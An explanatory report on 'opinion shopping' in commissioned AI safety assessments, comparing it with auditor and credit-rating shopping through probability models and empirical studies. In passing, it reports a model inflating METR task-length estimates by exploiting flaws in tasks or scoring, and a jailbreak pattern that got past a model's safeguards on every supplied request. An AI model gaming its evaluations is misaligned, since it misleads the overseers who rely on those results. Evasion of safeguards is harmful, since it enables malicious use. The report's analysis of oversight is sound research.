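# Opinion Shopping in Commissioned Safety Assessments of AI Systems

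## What is opinion shopping, and who assesses the safety of AI systems?

Opinion shopping is the practice of choosing, replacing or consulting outside assessors to obtain a favourable conclusion. The term comes from company auditing, where a business picks and pays the accounting firm that checks its accounts. AI developers are now in a similar position, because they usually decide which outside organisations test their models for dangerous abilities or check their safety practices. Customers, lawmakers and the public read the results.

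Suppose a developer is about to release a model and wants an outside report on whether it could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Three competent, honest evaluators could do the work. The developer has worked with all three and knows that one is stricter: it tests for longer, gives the model better tools, and has a lower threshold for calling a result worrying. The developer hires one of the other two. That evaluator honestly reports what it finds, and nobody has paid it to reach a particular conclusion. But the report's readers do not know that a stricter evaluator was available, or why the developer did not hire it.

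Assessors can differ this much even when they apply the same rules. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) used three AI models to grade 5,000 answers against OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of the answers as problematic, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Gemini and o3 flagged similar shares but agreed with each other on only about 77% of the answers. The paper attributes most of the disagreements to different readings of the rules rather than to mistakes. Because the graders were AI models, the figures do not measure how much human evaluators differ. Still, a developer free to choose its grader could have cut its count of violations by about a quarter by picking o3 instead of Claude.

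### Opinion shopping and two related problems

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates companies that sell shares to the public, defines opinion shopping as "the search for an auditor willing to support a proposed ..." that would help a company reach its reporting objectives, even though the treatment might frustrate reliable reporting. DeFond, Zhang and Zhao quote this definition in *Do Managers Successfully Shop for Compliant Auditors?*. It covers shopping for an auditor who will accept how the company records a single item, as well as for a favorable opinion on its accounts as a whole.

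Opinion shopping includes both switching to an amenable auditor and keeping one the firm already has, according to the American Accounting Association's *Opinion-shopping for auditors pays off for troubled firms* (2019). A client can also shop by consulting another auditor. The Treadway Commission, a 1980s US inquiry into fraudulent financial reporting, noted that managers may do this when they disagree with their auditor, according to *Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition*.

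A client can have a good reason to seek a second opinion, because the first auditor may be wrong. The client's purpose determines whether this is opinion shopping, and outsiders can rarely see that purpose. A developer that drops an evaluator may want a milder verdict, but it may also want a faster team, tighter security or a specialist in viruses. Its reasons may also be political. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports attacks on some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a long-standing concern about AI risk. A developer could cite those ties as its reason for going elsewhere, and outsiders could not tell whether that was the real reason. Showing that opinion shopping happens therefore requires inferring the motive from a pattern of choices.

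Two other problems often travel with opinion shopping. One is pressure on an assessor whom the client has already hired. The client might threaten to withhold the next contract, or complain until a finding loses its edge. The SEC's *Final Rule* on improper influence over auditors deals with this. It covers people who knew, or should have known, that their action could make the company's accounts materially misleading if it succeeded, and it applies whenever the auditor has to exercise professional judgement. An assessor who gives in to pressure writes something other than what it believes. Opinion shopping needs no such lapse, since the client has only to find an assessor who already believes the convenient thing. (The threat of shopping can of course be a form of pressure: an assessor who knows that the client could leave has a reason to be gentle.)

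The other problem is selective disclosure, or publishing the favourable assessments and withholding the rest. For example, before releasing its Llama 4 models, Meta privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that uses users' votes to rank models on general quality rather than safety. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites simulations in which testing 20 variants raises the expected best score by about 50 points. A company benefits from this if it can publish the best score and withhold the others. This differs from opinion shopping because the same assessor scored every variant.

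Opinion shopping and selective disclosure can overlap. If the developer in the opening case commissioned all three evaluators and published only the mildest report, it would be doing both. The two practices still need different remedies. A duty to publish every finished report would expose the two reports the developer withheld, but it would not address cases where the developer never hired a strict evaluator.

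### Who relies on an assessment

A hospital considering an AI system, an insurer pricing a policy and a regulator deciding whether to intervene all have to judge whether the developer's safety claims are true. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) expect shared outside assessments to spare such organizations from testing the most advanced models themselves, which few could do well. They add that a company might cite an audit in court as evidence that it took reasonable care. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise expects outside evaluation to help validate developers' claims, support purchasing decisions and increase public trust.

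These readers do not all want the same thing from a report. A buyer who will depend on the system wants the truth about it, but one who mainly wants a document to produce after an accident may be content with a lenient assessor. Members of the public bear the risk in either case and have no say in who is hired to do the assessment. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026, warns that a badly built system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

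Readers cannot simply repeat a safety assessment to check it, partly because developers keep some of the necessary information secret, in some cases legitimately. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. The necessary expertise is also scarce. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely reveals the exact conditions of a test, or whether anyone softened or withheld a negative finding. Some developers do not even name their evaluators. As of January 2026, Google DeepMind often mentioned outside assessment without identifying who had done it. Readers who do not know which assessor a company hired are even less likely to know which ones it passed over.

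### What the assessors do

In this report, an assessor is any outside person or body that gives a conclusion on a client's conduct or product. An assessment is commissioned when the party being assessed chooses the assessor, whether or not the assessor is paid. Several quite different activities fit this definition.

A capability evaluation is a technical test of what a model can do. The result depends heavily on the evaluator's decisions, as OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) explains with examples. One decision is how much computation to allow. When the UK's AI Security Institute raised the limit in a hacking test from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the higher limit, so an evaluator who allowed less computation would have found the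 model less capable.

Evaluators also decide what counts as a success. METR, a non-profit evaluator, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they would take a human. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that the model had achieved some of its successes by exploiting flaws in the tasks or their scoring. Excluding those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. The more careful procedure made the model look less capable, and so less dangerous. A client that prefers the evaluator with the lower estimate is therefore not always choosing the worse evaluator.

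A safeguard test checks whether an attacker can get past the protections around a model. The UK institute's experts found a single attack pattern that made GPT-5.5 produce forbidden hacking content for every malicious request OpenAI supplied. A less skilled team might have reported that the protections held. Both reports would accurately describe what the testers managed to do, so OpenAI recommends matching the test to the strongest credible attacker.

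An audit checks a company's claims or practices against a stated standard and reaches a conclusion. For a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models), the standard may be its own frontier AI framework, the rules it has published for finding and limiting catastrophic risks. These frameworks tend to let the developer decide when to use outside evaluators. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) quotes Anthropic's promise of external evaluation "as appropriate" and OpenAI's "when available and feasible". Illinois, by contrast, will require annual third-party audits.

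In a risk report, a developer argues that the risks from its models are acceptable. A reviewer examines the evidence, often including confidential material, and judges whether the conclusion follows. METR has done several such reviews for Anthropic. In notes published on the forum LessWrong, Buck, a researcher at Redwood Research, distinguishes this analysis of evidence from tests that generate new facts, and doubts that one organisation needs to do both. Buck also asks whether a report's conclusion rests on facts that the report does not state. If it does, readers are trusting the assessor's judgement as well as its honesty, and a client can choose an assessor whose judgement suits it.

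A legal opinion is a lawyer's written view on whether a product, plan or past action complies with the law. The lawyer usually takes the client's account of the facts as given, and the client may want the opinion partly to show good faith if a regulator later disagrees.

Some outside work on AI systems involves no verdict on their safety. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, counts providing expertise or extra staff for a developer's own tests as a function of third-party assessment. An outside organisation named in a release document may therefore not have judged the system's safety.

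### Who the assessors are

Most specialist evaluators are small, and many are non-profits. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that METR had between 21 and 50 staff and that Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models, had perhaps 15 to 20. They estimated that the whole field of dedicated safety evaluation for frontier AI had a few hundred full-time employees. Government institutes also test models. The UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had considerably less. Brundage and colleagues also list law firms and accounting firms as potential auditors.

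The field grew in the autumn of 2026, after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with nearly the access of an employee. Anthropic engaged the consulting firm Accenture, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. METR's team began receiving similar access in October. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that one of the four will place six people at OpenAI for four months.

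Having more assessors adds expertise but also gives developers more choice. A developer with only one qualified evaluator available can decline to be tested but cannot shop among evaluators. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) observe that frontier companies largely control who conducts the tests, what the tests cover, who pays and what becomes public. Evaluators have recognised some of this problem. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks companies to embed several organisations and let them disclose where their conclusions differ.

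### What an auditor's opinion is

Most of the evidence on opinion shopping comes from audits of company accounts, where opinions take an unusually standard form. Managers prepare the financial statements, and an outside auditor examines them and gives an opinion on whether they follow the accounting rules. An auditor with no reservations gives a clean opinion. Otherwise, the auditor can accept the accounts except for a particular matter, reject them, or decline to give an opinion because there is too little evidence. Even a clean opinion provides only reasonable assurance, and Brundage and colleagues describe a persistent gap between this level of assurance and the public's belief that an audit rules out fraud.

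US auditors must issue a warning, called a going-concern opinion, when they have substantial doubt that a company will survive the coming year. According to DeFond, Zhang and Zhao, earlier research found that share prices react badly to these opinions and that executives suffer for them, so managers have a motive to find an auditor who will leave the warning out. An auditor can err by issuing the warning to a sound company (a false alarm) or by omitting it for a company that then collapses (a missed failure). Researchers can count both errors because it eventually becomes public which companies failed.

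AI assessment has no equivalent yet. There are no agreed audit criteria for frontier systems, and Brundage and colleagues found that the line between passing and failing an evaluation is often implicit. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that the lack of technical standards makes assessors' results hard to compare. A client can therefore shop for a favorable scope, budget or scoring method without asking anyone for a clean verdict. A model's dangers also do not reliably become apparent within a year, as a company's failure tends to.

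A client's choice of assessor does not always make a favourable report less informative. If the three evaluators in the opening case applied the same threshold, or if the developer could not tell in advance which was strictest, its choice would give readers no reason to discount the result.

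## How can a choice among honest assessors mislead the reader of a report?

A developer that cannot tell in advance which evaluator is strictest can find out by trying them one after another. It commissions an assessment and, if the conclusion is unfavourable, keeps the report to itself and goes to the next evaluator. Although every evaluator writes exactly what it believes, the published report is weaker evidence than it seems, and a simple probability calculation shows by how much.

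### Trying assessors until one approves

Suppose that a system is inadequate, meaning that its protections are too weak for release. A competent assessor will usually notice, but not always. Call p the probability that an assessor passes the system anyway (a missed failure). The assessor catches the problem with probability 1 − p. If n assessors make their mistakes independently of one another, all n catch it with probability (1 − p)^n, so the probability that at least one of them passes the system is

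1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose each assessor independently has a 20% chance of passing an inadequate system. A developer who tries three assessors then has a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) of getting at least one favourable report, and a developer who tries five has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵).

The reader sees only that report. Suppose the reader is initially 70% confident that the system is adequate. Assessors also raise false alarms, so suppose an adequate system passes with probability 0.9. Out of 1,000 such systems, 700 would be adequate and 300 would not. If each goes to a single assessor, 630 of the adequate systems (90% of 700) and 60 of the inadequate ones (20% of 300) receive favourable reports. Since 630 of those 690 reports are right, a favourable report should raise the reader's confidence from 70% to 91%.

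If every developer can instead try up to five assessors in secret, stopping at the first favourable report, practically all 700 adequate systems get one, since five false alarms in a row happen once in 100,000 cases. About 202 of the inadequate systems, or 67%, also get one. Of these 902 favourable reports, 700 are right, so the reader's confidence that a system is adequate should rise only to 78%. The chance that the system is inadequate has gone from 9% to 22%, although no assessor has lowered its standards.

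| Assessors a developer may try in secret | Inadequate systems that obtain a favourable report | Confidence that a favourable report justifies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 91% |
| 3 | 49% | 83% |
| 5 | 67% | 78% |
| 10 | 89% | 72% |

Much of the harm comes from keeping the history of assessments secret. A reader who knew that the first assessor had approved the system could still be 91% confident. If the first assessor had rejected it and the second had approved it, the reader could be only 57% confident, and if the third had approved it after two rejections, only 14%. The 78% is an average over all these histories, and the reader cannot tell which one led to the report.

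Second opinions also do some good. If each developer could get only one assessment, false alarms would hold back 70 of the 700 adequate systems, and a second assessor would clear 63 of those. Banning second opinions would therefore hurt developers with sound products, while allowing them would not harm a reader who could see every verdict in order.

### When assessors share their mistakes

All these figures assume independence, meaning that once we know whether the system is adequate, knowing one assessor's verdict doesn't help us predict another's. But real assessors may run the same published tests, hire from the same few research groups and worry about the same dangers. In that case, if one assessor misses a problem, the others are more likely to miss it too.

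In the extreme case, all five assessors always agree, so the developer gains nothing by going from one to the next. The inadequate system still has a 20% chance of a favourable report, and that report still justifies 91% confidence. In an intermediate case, where the assessors all reach the same verdict on half of the systems and judge the other half independently, a favourable report justifies 84% confidence if the developer has five secret tries. The frequent disagreements between the AI graders in *Stress-Testing Model Specs* suggest that assessors of AI models probably also fall between the extremes.

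However, shared tests make additional approvals less informative. Five independent approvals, all published, with no rejections, would justify more than 99.9% confidence, but five approvals from assessors who always agree justify no more confidence than one. A blind spot common to all the assessors is worse, because it raises p for each of them and the client doesn't need to shop.

Credit-rating agencies, which grade the risk that a borrower will not repay, had such a blind spot before the 2008 financial crisis. *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009) gives anecdotal evidence that a main cause of the failed ratings was reliance on statistical models that did not allow for many loans defaulting together in a downturn. *Credit rating industry* (Jeon and Lovo, 2013), a survey of research on the agencies, reports that Fitch's 2007 model assumed constantly rising house prices and would break down if prices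 fell by 2%. Another opinion from an agency that made the same assumption would have reassured investors without protecting them.

### Shopping that leaves no rejected reports

A client that already knows which assessor is lenient needs to commission only one assessment. Suppose one assessor passes half of all inadequate systems, rather than the typical fifth. A favourable report from it justifies 81% confidence that the system is adequate, but a reader who takes it for a typical assessor will be 91% confident. Clients can learn about leniency from earlier work, from published methods, or by asking. Credit rating agencies, as part of their service, explain their model to the client and indicate the likely grade before the client decides whether to go ahead. An agency can lose business by being strict. Sangiorgi and Spatt (2015), in *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias*, cite a press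 report that Moody's share of ratings for commercial mortgage deals fell from 75% to 25% after it raised its standards.

An assessor has the most to fear from losing a client that provides most of its income. It may never write anything it thinks false and still settle close calls in that client's favour. Concern for its reputation discourages this, because its assessments lose their value if readers stop believing them. But in the theory that Jeon and Lovo survey, reputation keeps rating agencies truthful only under some conditions. In a model by Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, an agency that earns much of its income from ratings first builds a reputation for truthfulness, and once that reputation is strong enough, being lax becomes more profitable. In Jeon and Lovo's own model, a new agency that must establish itself within a limited time cannot credibly promise truthful ratings.

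A client can get a favorable report from even the strictest assessor by narrowing the scope, because p depends on the question. If the contract leaves out the part of the system where the fault lies, every assessor will miss that fault. The report can state its scope accurately and still mislead a reader who sees only the headline conclusion.

### Should readers treat silence as bad news?

A developer that withholds a bad report is counting on readers not to infer bad results from its silence. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom gave reasons to think that readers would make this inference. Economists call the argument unravelling.

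Suppose everyone knows that each developer has a safety score from 1 to 5, which it can publish at no cost and cannot fake. Developers with a 5 publish. Readers infer that the rest have at most a 4, and 2.5 on average if the scores are evenly spread. Developers with a 4 or a 3 now look worse than they are, so they publish too. Readers then infer that any developer still silent has a 1 or a 2, so those with a 2 also publish. Only developers with a 1 stay silent, and readers can infer their score. On this argument, no rule requiring publication is needed, because readers' scepticism pushes developers to publish anyway.

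The argument depends on readers knowing that there is a score to publish. Each of the 1,000 systems in the earlier example has had one assessment. If readers know this, they should be only 23% confident that a system is adequate when its developer publishes nothing. But if half of the developers never commissioned an assessment, and readers cannot tell which half, they should be 59% confident, because they cannot distinguish a developer hiding a bad report from one that has no report.

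The argument also fails when publishing a result could harm the developer, as Sangiorgi and Spatt note. A developer with a good result might keep it private to protect its secrets, and one with a bad result can give the same reason. Even readers who know the assessment took place then have to guess why its result was withheld.

### Two models of credit-rating shopping, and a third with sceptical investors

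In credit ratings, the conditions for unravelling often don't hold. Investors used to pay for ratings by subscription, but in the early 1970s the agencies began to charge the issuer, the party that wants to borrow, partly because photocopiers let investors share the rating books without paying. According to Jeon and Lovo, the issuer pays one fee for the assessment and another if it wants the agency to publish the result. The issuer learns the provisional grade, called a shadow rating, before deciding whether to publish it.

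In Skreta and Veldkamp's 2009 model, every ratings agency is honest. Each makes a forecast of an asset's value that is neither too high nor too low on average, and the issuer publishes the most favourable one. Forecasts for a simple bond are nearly the same, so the issuer gains little by choosing among them. Forecasts for a complicated asset vary more. If the errors follow a bell curve, the highest of three forecasts exceeds the true value by about 0.85 standard deviations on average, and doubling the standard deviation doubles this bias. Skreta and Veldkamp use the model to explain the timing of ratings inflation. Issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s, yet upgrades were more common than downgrades until shortly before the financial crisis. They argue that the assets had become more complex. The model assumes naive investors, who do not allow for the issuer's choice of which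 rating to publish.

Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2012) also drop the assumption that agencies are honest. In their model, an agency can inflate a rating to win the issuer's business, at some risk to its reputation. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, summarise an earlier draft of that paper as finding that agencies inflate ratings more readily as the share of naive investors grows. In both models, competition makes the problem worse by giving the issuer more ratings to choose from. In the 2012 model, it also makes reputation a weaker restraint on inflating ratings.

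It might seem that sceptical investors would cure the problem. Sangiorgi and Spatt show that they cure only part of it. Their model has two truthful agencies, each of which gives a project a high or a low rating. An issuer whose first rating is high sometimes buys a second, and hides it if it is low. Investors who see a single high rating cannot tell whether a low one exists, so they pay

price = value given one high rating − (probability of a hidden low rating × value lost if there is one)

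Suppose a project costs 1.00 to carry out and is worth 1.20 if its only rating is high, but 0.80 if it has one high and one low rating. If investors put the chance of a hidden low rating at one in four, they pay 1.20 − 0.25 × 0.40 = 1.10. That price is right on average, so investors as a group are not fooled. But an issuer with a hidden low rating can sell a project worth 0.80 for 1.10, and so carries out a project that should not have gone ahead. An issuer that never sought a second rating gets only 1.10 for a project worth 1.20, because it cannot prove that it did not shop. In AI, general suspicion of commissioned reports would likewise take credit away from careful developers and still let some unsafe systems through.

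The model also explains why issuers buy too many ratings. A second rating that the issuer can hide can only raise the issuer's price or leave it unchanged, so it is worth more to the issuer than to society. If investors could see each purchase, unravelling would lead issuers to disclose their ratings, and the bias would disappear.

### What happened when Fitch grew

Becker and Milbourn tested the effect of competition on real ratings. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) had dominated the market for decades when Fitch, a much smaller rival, expanded, partly by buying competitors. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Its growth varied by industry. Between the first and second halves of the sample period, 1995 to 2006, its average share rose from 8% to 28% in construction but only from 29% to 34% in utilities. Becker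 and Milbourn used this variation to test whether the two older agencies changed their ratings more in the industries where Fitch gained more. They allowed for permanent differences between industries and for changes that affected all industries in a given year.

They found that ratings rose with competition. When Fitch's share went up by 14 percentage points (one standard deviation), the average company rating rose by about a fifth of a step on the rating scale. In a stricter comparison, which followed the same companies over time and controlled for their accounts, the rise was a ninth of a step. The effect was larger for companies with more debt, which had more to gain from a good rating.

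The ratings also became worse at distinguishing safe companies from risky ones, and bond prices followed them less closely. Where Fitch's share was low (13%), companies rated below investment grade (the threshold for a reasonably safe borrower) were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those above it, compared with only 2.2 times where its share was high (31%). These figures come from a simple model and rest on fewer than 200 defaults. After accounting data and industry differences were included, the predictive power of ratings still fell by almost two-thirds, though the effect was only weakly significant in the most demanding version.

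Becker and Milbourn do not read this as confirmation of the shopping models, although it resembles what they predict. Moody's and S&P rate essentially every taxable corporate bond issued publicly in the United States, whether or not the issuer pays, so a company cannot suppress a rating it dislikes. The bonds that Fitch also rated tended to have lower ratings from the other two. This might mean that disappointed companies sought another opinion, but it cannot explain why the older agencies' ratings rose where Fitch was strong. Becker and Milbourn think it more likely that competition cut the future profits that a good reputation would protect, and so weakened the incentive to be accurate. If so, competition from another assessor made the existing ones less reliable even where clients could not hide bad results.

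The case against competition among assessors is not settled, and other researchers dispute the finding itself. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, examined the same market, corrected for unobserved differences between industries, and found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings. The direction of the effect also seems to depend on the competitor. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* finds that, between 2000 and 2016, S&P and Moody's rated government debt higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after the smaller agency DBRS did. And when S&P began rating insurers, a market A. M. Best had monopolized, it applied stricter standards than A. M. Best, according to research that Jeon and Lovo cite. A client with a strong product may want a strict assessor, because a grade that weak rivals cannot get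 sets it apart.

Issuers can shop for ratings more easily with structured securities, which banks assemble from pools of loans. An agency cannot rate these from public accounts, so an issuer can prevent a rating by withholding information. *Credit Rating Crisis* finds that slices of these securities that only one agency had rated were more likely to be downgraded later, as one would expect if issuers had hidden worse opinions. But two or three agencies had rated more than 80% of the slices, which limits how far shopping can explain the disaster.

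Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, found that among slices with the top grade, those rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them, although investors had paid extra for the second opinion. This is hard to explain if agencies rate honestly and clients merely choose among them. When a competitor used more lenient assumptions, an agency would adjust its rating upward beyond what its own model supported, which Griffin and colleagues call catering. In this market, then, the clients' freedom to choose made the agencies' ratings less honest.

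### Conditions that favour opinion shopping

Opinion shopping benefits clients most when standards are vague, there are many assessors, switching between them is easy, searches are secret and readers are credulous. These conditions reinforce one another, and removing one can make another nearly harmless. For example, a client's ability to choose among ten assessors matters much less if readers can see every opinion the client sought.

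Vague standards widen the gap between the mildest and the strictest honest conclusions. Corporate bonds have long records and standard accounts, and different agencies' ratings of them tend to be close. AI evaluators have no agreed pass mark, so they have more room to differ. When standards are vague, a choice among even a few assessors can mislead the reader, and two are enough in Sangiorgi and Spatt's model.

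Shopping is more attractive when another assessment costs little compared with what a better result is worth. Jeon and Lovo put the fee for rating a $200 million ten-year bond at $80,000 to $100,000. If a better grade lowers the interest rate by a tenth of a percentage point, the issuer saves $200,000 a year. Sangiorgi and Spatt find that high enough fees would stop issuers from shopping, and that charging for the provisional rating reduces shopping without ending it. A 2008 settlement between New York's attorney general and the three big rating agencies required such upfront fees. For an AI developer, the fee may matter less than the weeks needed to give a new team secure access and teach it how the system works, especially when a release date is near.

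Sangiorgi and Spatt would address secrecy first, by requiring issuers to disclose every provisional rating they receive. The SEC proposed such a rule in 2009 but did not adopt it. The corporate bond market already has part of the same protection, because an agency that can work from public accounts can publish a rating nobody requested. An outside evaluator can do the same for an AI model only as far as public access allows.

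Readers can act credulously without being foolish, and Jeon and Lovo think regulation is the most sensible explanation of the "naive" investor. From 1936, American national banks could buy only bonds classed as investment grade in at least two rating manuals. This gave a bank reason to pay more for a bond with the right grade, whether or not it believed the grade. In 2010 Congress ordered federal agencies to stop relying on ratings in their rules, but ratings remained in investment guidelines and private contracts, so issuers still had reason to want a good one.

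## Do companies succeed in shopping for audit opinions?

The first researchers to look for opinion shopping in company auditing compared the last opinion from a company's old auditor with the first from its new one. If shopping worked, opinions should have improved after a switch, but mostly they did not. In 1982 Chow and Rice studied companies that had received a qualified opinion, in which the auditor accepts the accounts except for a particular matter. Companies that then changed auditors were no less likely to receive another qualified opinion than those that stayed, according to Desai, Kidwell and colleagues (2024) in *Do publicly traded companies engage in opinion shopping*. Krishnan (1994) and Krishnan and Stephens (1995) also found no improvement. Smith (1986) examined 139 switches that followed an unfavourable opinion and suspected shopping in only five, according to Choi, Chung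 and colleagues (2014) in *Auditor Switching for Opinion Shopping, and Subsequent Audit Quality and Audit Fee*.

In *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, Lennox (2000) argued that these results show neither that companies avoided shopping for opinions nor that they tried and failed because the new auditors refused, since a before-and-after comparison can miss successful shopping.

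### What a before-and-after comparison misses

Suppose 100 companies with worsening finances all received clean opinions last year. This year their auditors would give 60 of them an unfavourable opinion, so all 100 move to milder auditors, who give one to only 40. Switching has spared 20 companies an unfavourable opinion. Yet a researcher who compares the old auditors' last opinions with the new auditors' first ones sees unfavourable opinions rise from 0 to 40, and concludes that switching doesn't help. The useful comparison is with the opinions the old auditors would have given this year, which can't be observed.

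The early comparisons also left out companies that kept their auditors, so they missed any company that stayed because no other auditor would have given a milder opinion.

### Lennox's method, step by step

Lennox estimated the reports that nobody saw from the reports that similar companies received. He began with a statistical model that estimates a company's probability of an unfavourable opinion from its last opinion, whether it has just changed auditors, and other published facts such as its profits, debts and size. In the model, changing auditors can affect this probability more for some companies than for others.

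He then used the model to work out two probabilities for every company, whatever it had actually done: one as if it had kept its auditor, and one as if it had switched. The difference is what the company stood to gain by switching:

gain from switching = probability of an unfavourable opinion if it stays − probability if it switches

Suppose the model estimates that a company has a 60% chance of an unfavourable opinion if it keeps its auditor and a 40% chance if it switches. Its gain from switching is 20 percentage points. For another company the figures are 10% and 15%, so its gain is −5 points and it is better off keeping its auditor.

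The last step is to test whether these gains predict which companies switched auditors. If companies shop for opinions, those with more to gain should switch more often, whereas the gain should make no difference if they choose auditors only for their fees or expertise. The test controls for size, growth and financial trouble, which can also lead a company to change auditors.

British companies between 1988 and 1994 tended to keep or drop their auditors according to which choice was more likely to get them a favourable opinion. Had they made the opposite choices, they would have received unfavourable opinions more often. The evidence of shopping disappeared when Lennox left out the companies that kept their auditors. The early American studies may have missed it because they also left out such companies.

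### The American test

Disclosure rules still gave reason to doubt that shopping would succeed in the United States. American companies that change auditors must promptly tell the SEC and disclose any disagreements with the old auditor and any unfavourable opinions from the previous two years. British companies did not even have to notify the stock exchange. In *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees*, Lennox (2002) applied his method to 19,273 American company-years (one company in one year) from 1996 to 1998. Companies had dismissed their auditors in 828 of these. He left out auditors who had resigned, since the client had not chosen to replace them. About 7% of the opinions were unfavourable, and nearly nine in ten of those warned that the company might not survive.

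New auditors were milder, but only toward companies that had received an unfavourable opinion the year before. Lennox estimates that such a company, if it had a 60% chance of another unfavourable opinion from its old auditor, would have had about a 33% chance with a new one. For companies with a clean opinion the year before, switching slightly increased the risk of an unfavourable one, so that a 5% risk became about 7%.

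Companies were more likely to dismiss their auditor when this difference favored switching. The estimates imply that the 20-point gain in the invented case would raise a company's chance of dismissing its auditor from the average of 4.3% to about 8.6%. Most companies that stood to gain from switching therefore kept their auditor.

Lennox attributed 142 of the 828 dismissals, or 17%, to opinion shopping. According to the model, these companies cut their chance of an unfavourable opinion by 18 points on average, while the other 686 raised theirs by 1.7 points. Averaged over all 828 dismissals, the reduction is less than 2 points, so a study that pooled them would have shown almost no effect.

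Two other facts fit the shopping explanation. The 142 dismissals came late, on average 49 days before the end of the financial year, compared with 105 days for the others. By then a company has a better idea of what its auditor will write, and a new auditor has less time to find problems. Boards' audit committees approved only 38% of these dismissals, compared with 65% of the others.

Of the 163 companies that gave a reason for dismissing their auditor, 55 cited lower fees. Lennox dropped all 163 from the sample and got nearly the same result.

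### Shopping for opinions on internal controls

In 2002, after the collapse of the energy company Enron, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created a public regulator for auditors and made a committee of each company's independent directors responsible for hiring its auditor. Auditors also became more willing to warn that a company might fail. According to research that Desai and colleagues cite, 40% of companies that went bankrupt before Enron's collapse had first received a going-concern opinion, compared with 70% of those that went bankrupt afterwards.

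The Act introduced a separate audit opinion on a company's internal controls, the procedures meant to keep errors and fraud out of its accounts. An auditor that finds a material weakness, a flaw that could well let a serious misstatement through, must issue an adverse opinion. If the auditor judges the flaw to be only a "significant deficiency", it tells the managers and the audit committee, and the published opinion can still be clean. Honest auditors can disagree about how to classify a particular flaw. An assessor who finds a gap in an AI developer's safety procedures must make much the same judgement about how serious it is.

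Newton and colleagues applied Lennox's method to these opinions in *Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition*, using 11,361 company-years from 2005 to 2011. Every company began with one of the Big Four, the largest accounting firms, and 322 dismissed it. About 4% of the opinions were adverse. Companies' choices again matched what the model predicted they would gain. The evidence was weaker when they counted only moves from one Big Four firm to another, which suggests that the lenient auditors were more often smaller firms.

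Shopping was also more common where auditors competed harder. The researchers measured competition within each metropolitan area in three ways, two of them based on how close the nearest rival came to the current auditor's share of audit fees. On all three measures, companies' choices were related to predicted gains in the more competitive half of the markets. In the less competitive half, there was no relation in the main version of the test, but there was one in an alternative version. This agrees with the credit-rating models in which competition makes shopping worse.

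As in the 1990s, late dismissals looked the most suspicious. Eighty-five companies dismissed their auditors in the second half of the year and 237 in the first half. All nine variants of the main test found shopping among the late dismissals, and none found it among the early ones. Companies that switched late also went to firms outside the Big Four more often than those that switched early (54% against 33%).

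A company that hides a weakness may have to correct its accounts later. Newton and colleagues also found signs of shopping among the 1,124 company-years in their sample in which the accounts were wrong but nobody had reported a material weakness. Reports of material weaknesses fell from 629 in the first year of the new opinions to 141 in 2011, but shopping does not seem to explain the decline, because it was about as common in 2008–2011 as in 2005–2007.

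*Investor Sentiment and Audit Opinion Shopping*, a later paper from the American Accounting Association, found more shopping for internal-control opinions when investors were optimistic. Companies may have more to gain from a clean report at such times.

### Going-concern opinions after 2002

Newton and colleagues also tested whether companies shopped for auditors to avoid going-concern opinions. They found that companies did so before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act but found no such shopping after it, and suggested that companies now had more to gain from shopping for a clean internal-control opinion. Investors can often see for themselves that a company is short of money, but they can hardly see flaws in its internal controls.

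Their sample was poorly suited to detecting opinion shopping, though. It contained large, mostly healthy companies, and fewer than 1% had received a going-concern opinion. Only 91 company-years followed a year with such a warning. If warned companies are the ones that gain from switching auditors, as in Lennox's American data, the test had very few relevant cases.

Studies of companies in financial trouble do find opinion shopping after 2002. Desai and colleagues examined 3,795 company-years from 2004 to 2015 in which the company had made a loss and had more short-term debts than short-term assets. About a third received a going-concern warning, and about 8% changed auditors. A company that had received a warning the previous year was less likely to get another if it switched auditors. For an otherwise average company, the estimates imply a roughly 51% chance of another warning if it switched,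 compared with 60% if it stayed. This is a smaller difference than in Lennox's data from the 1990s.

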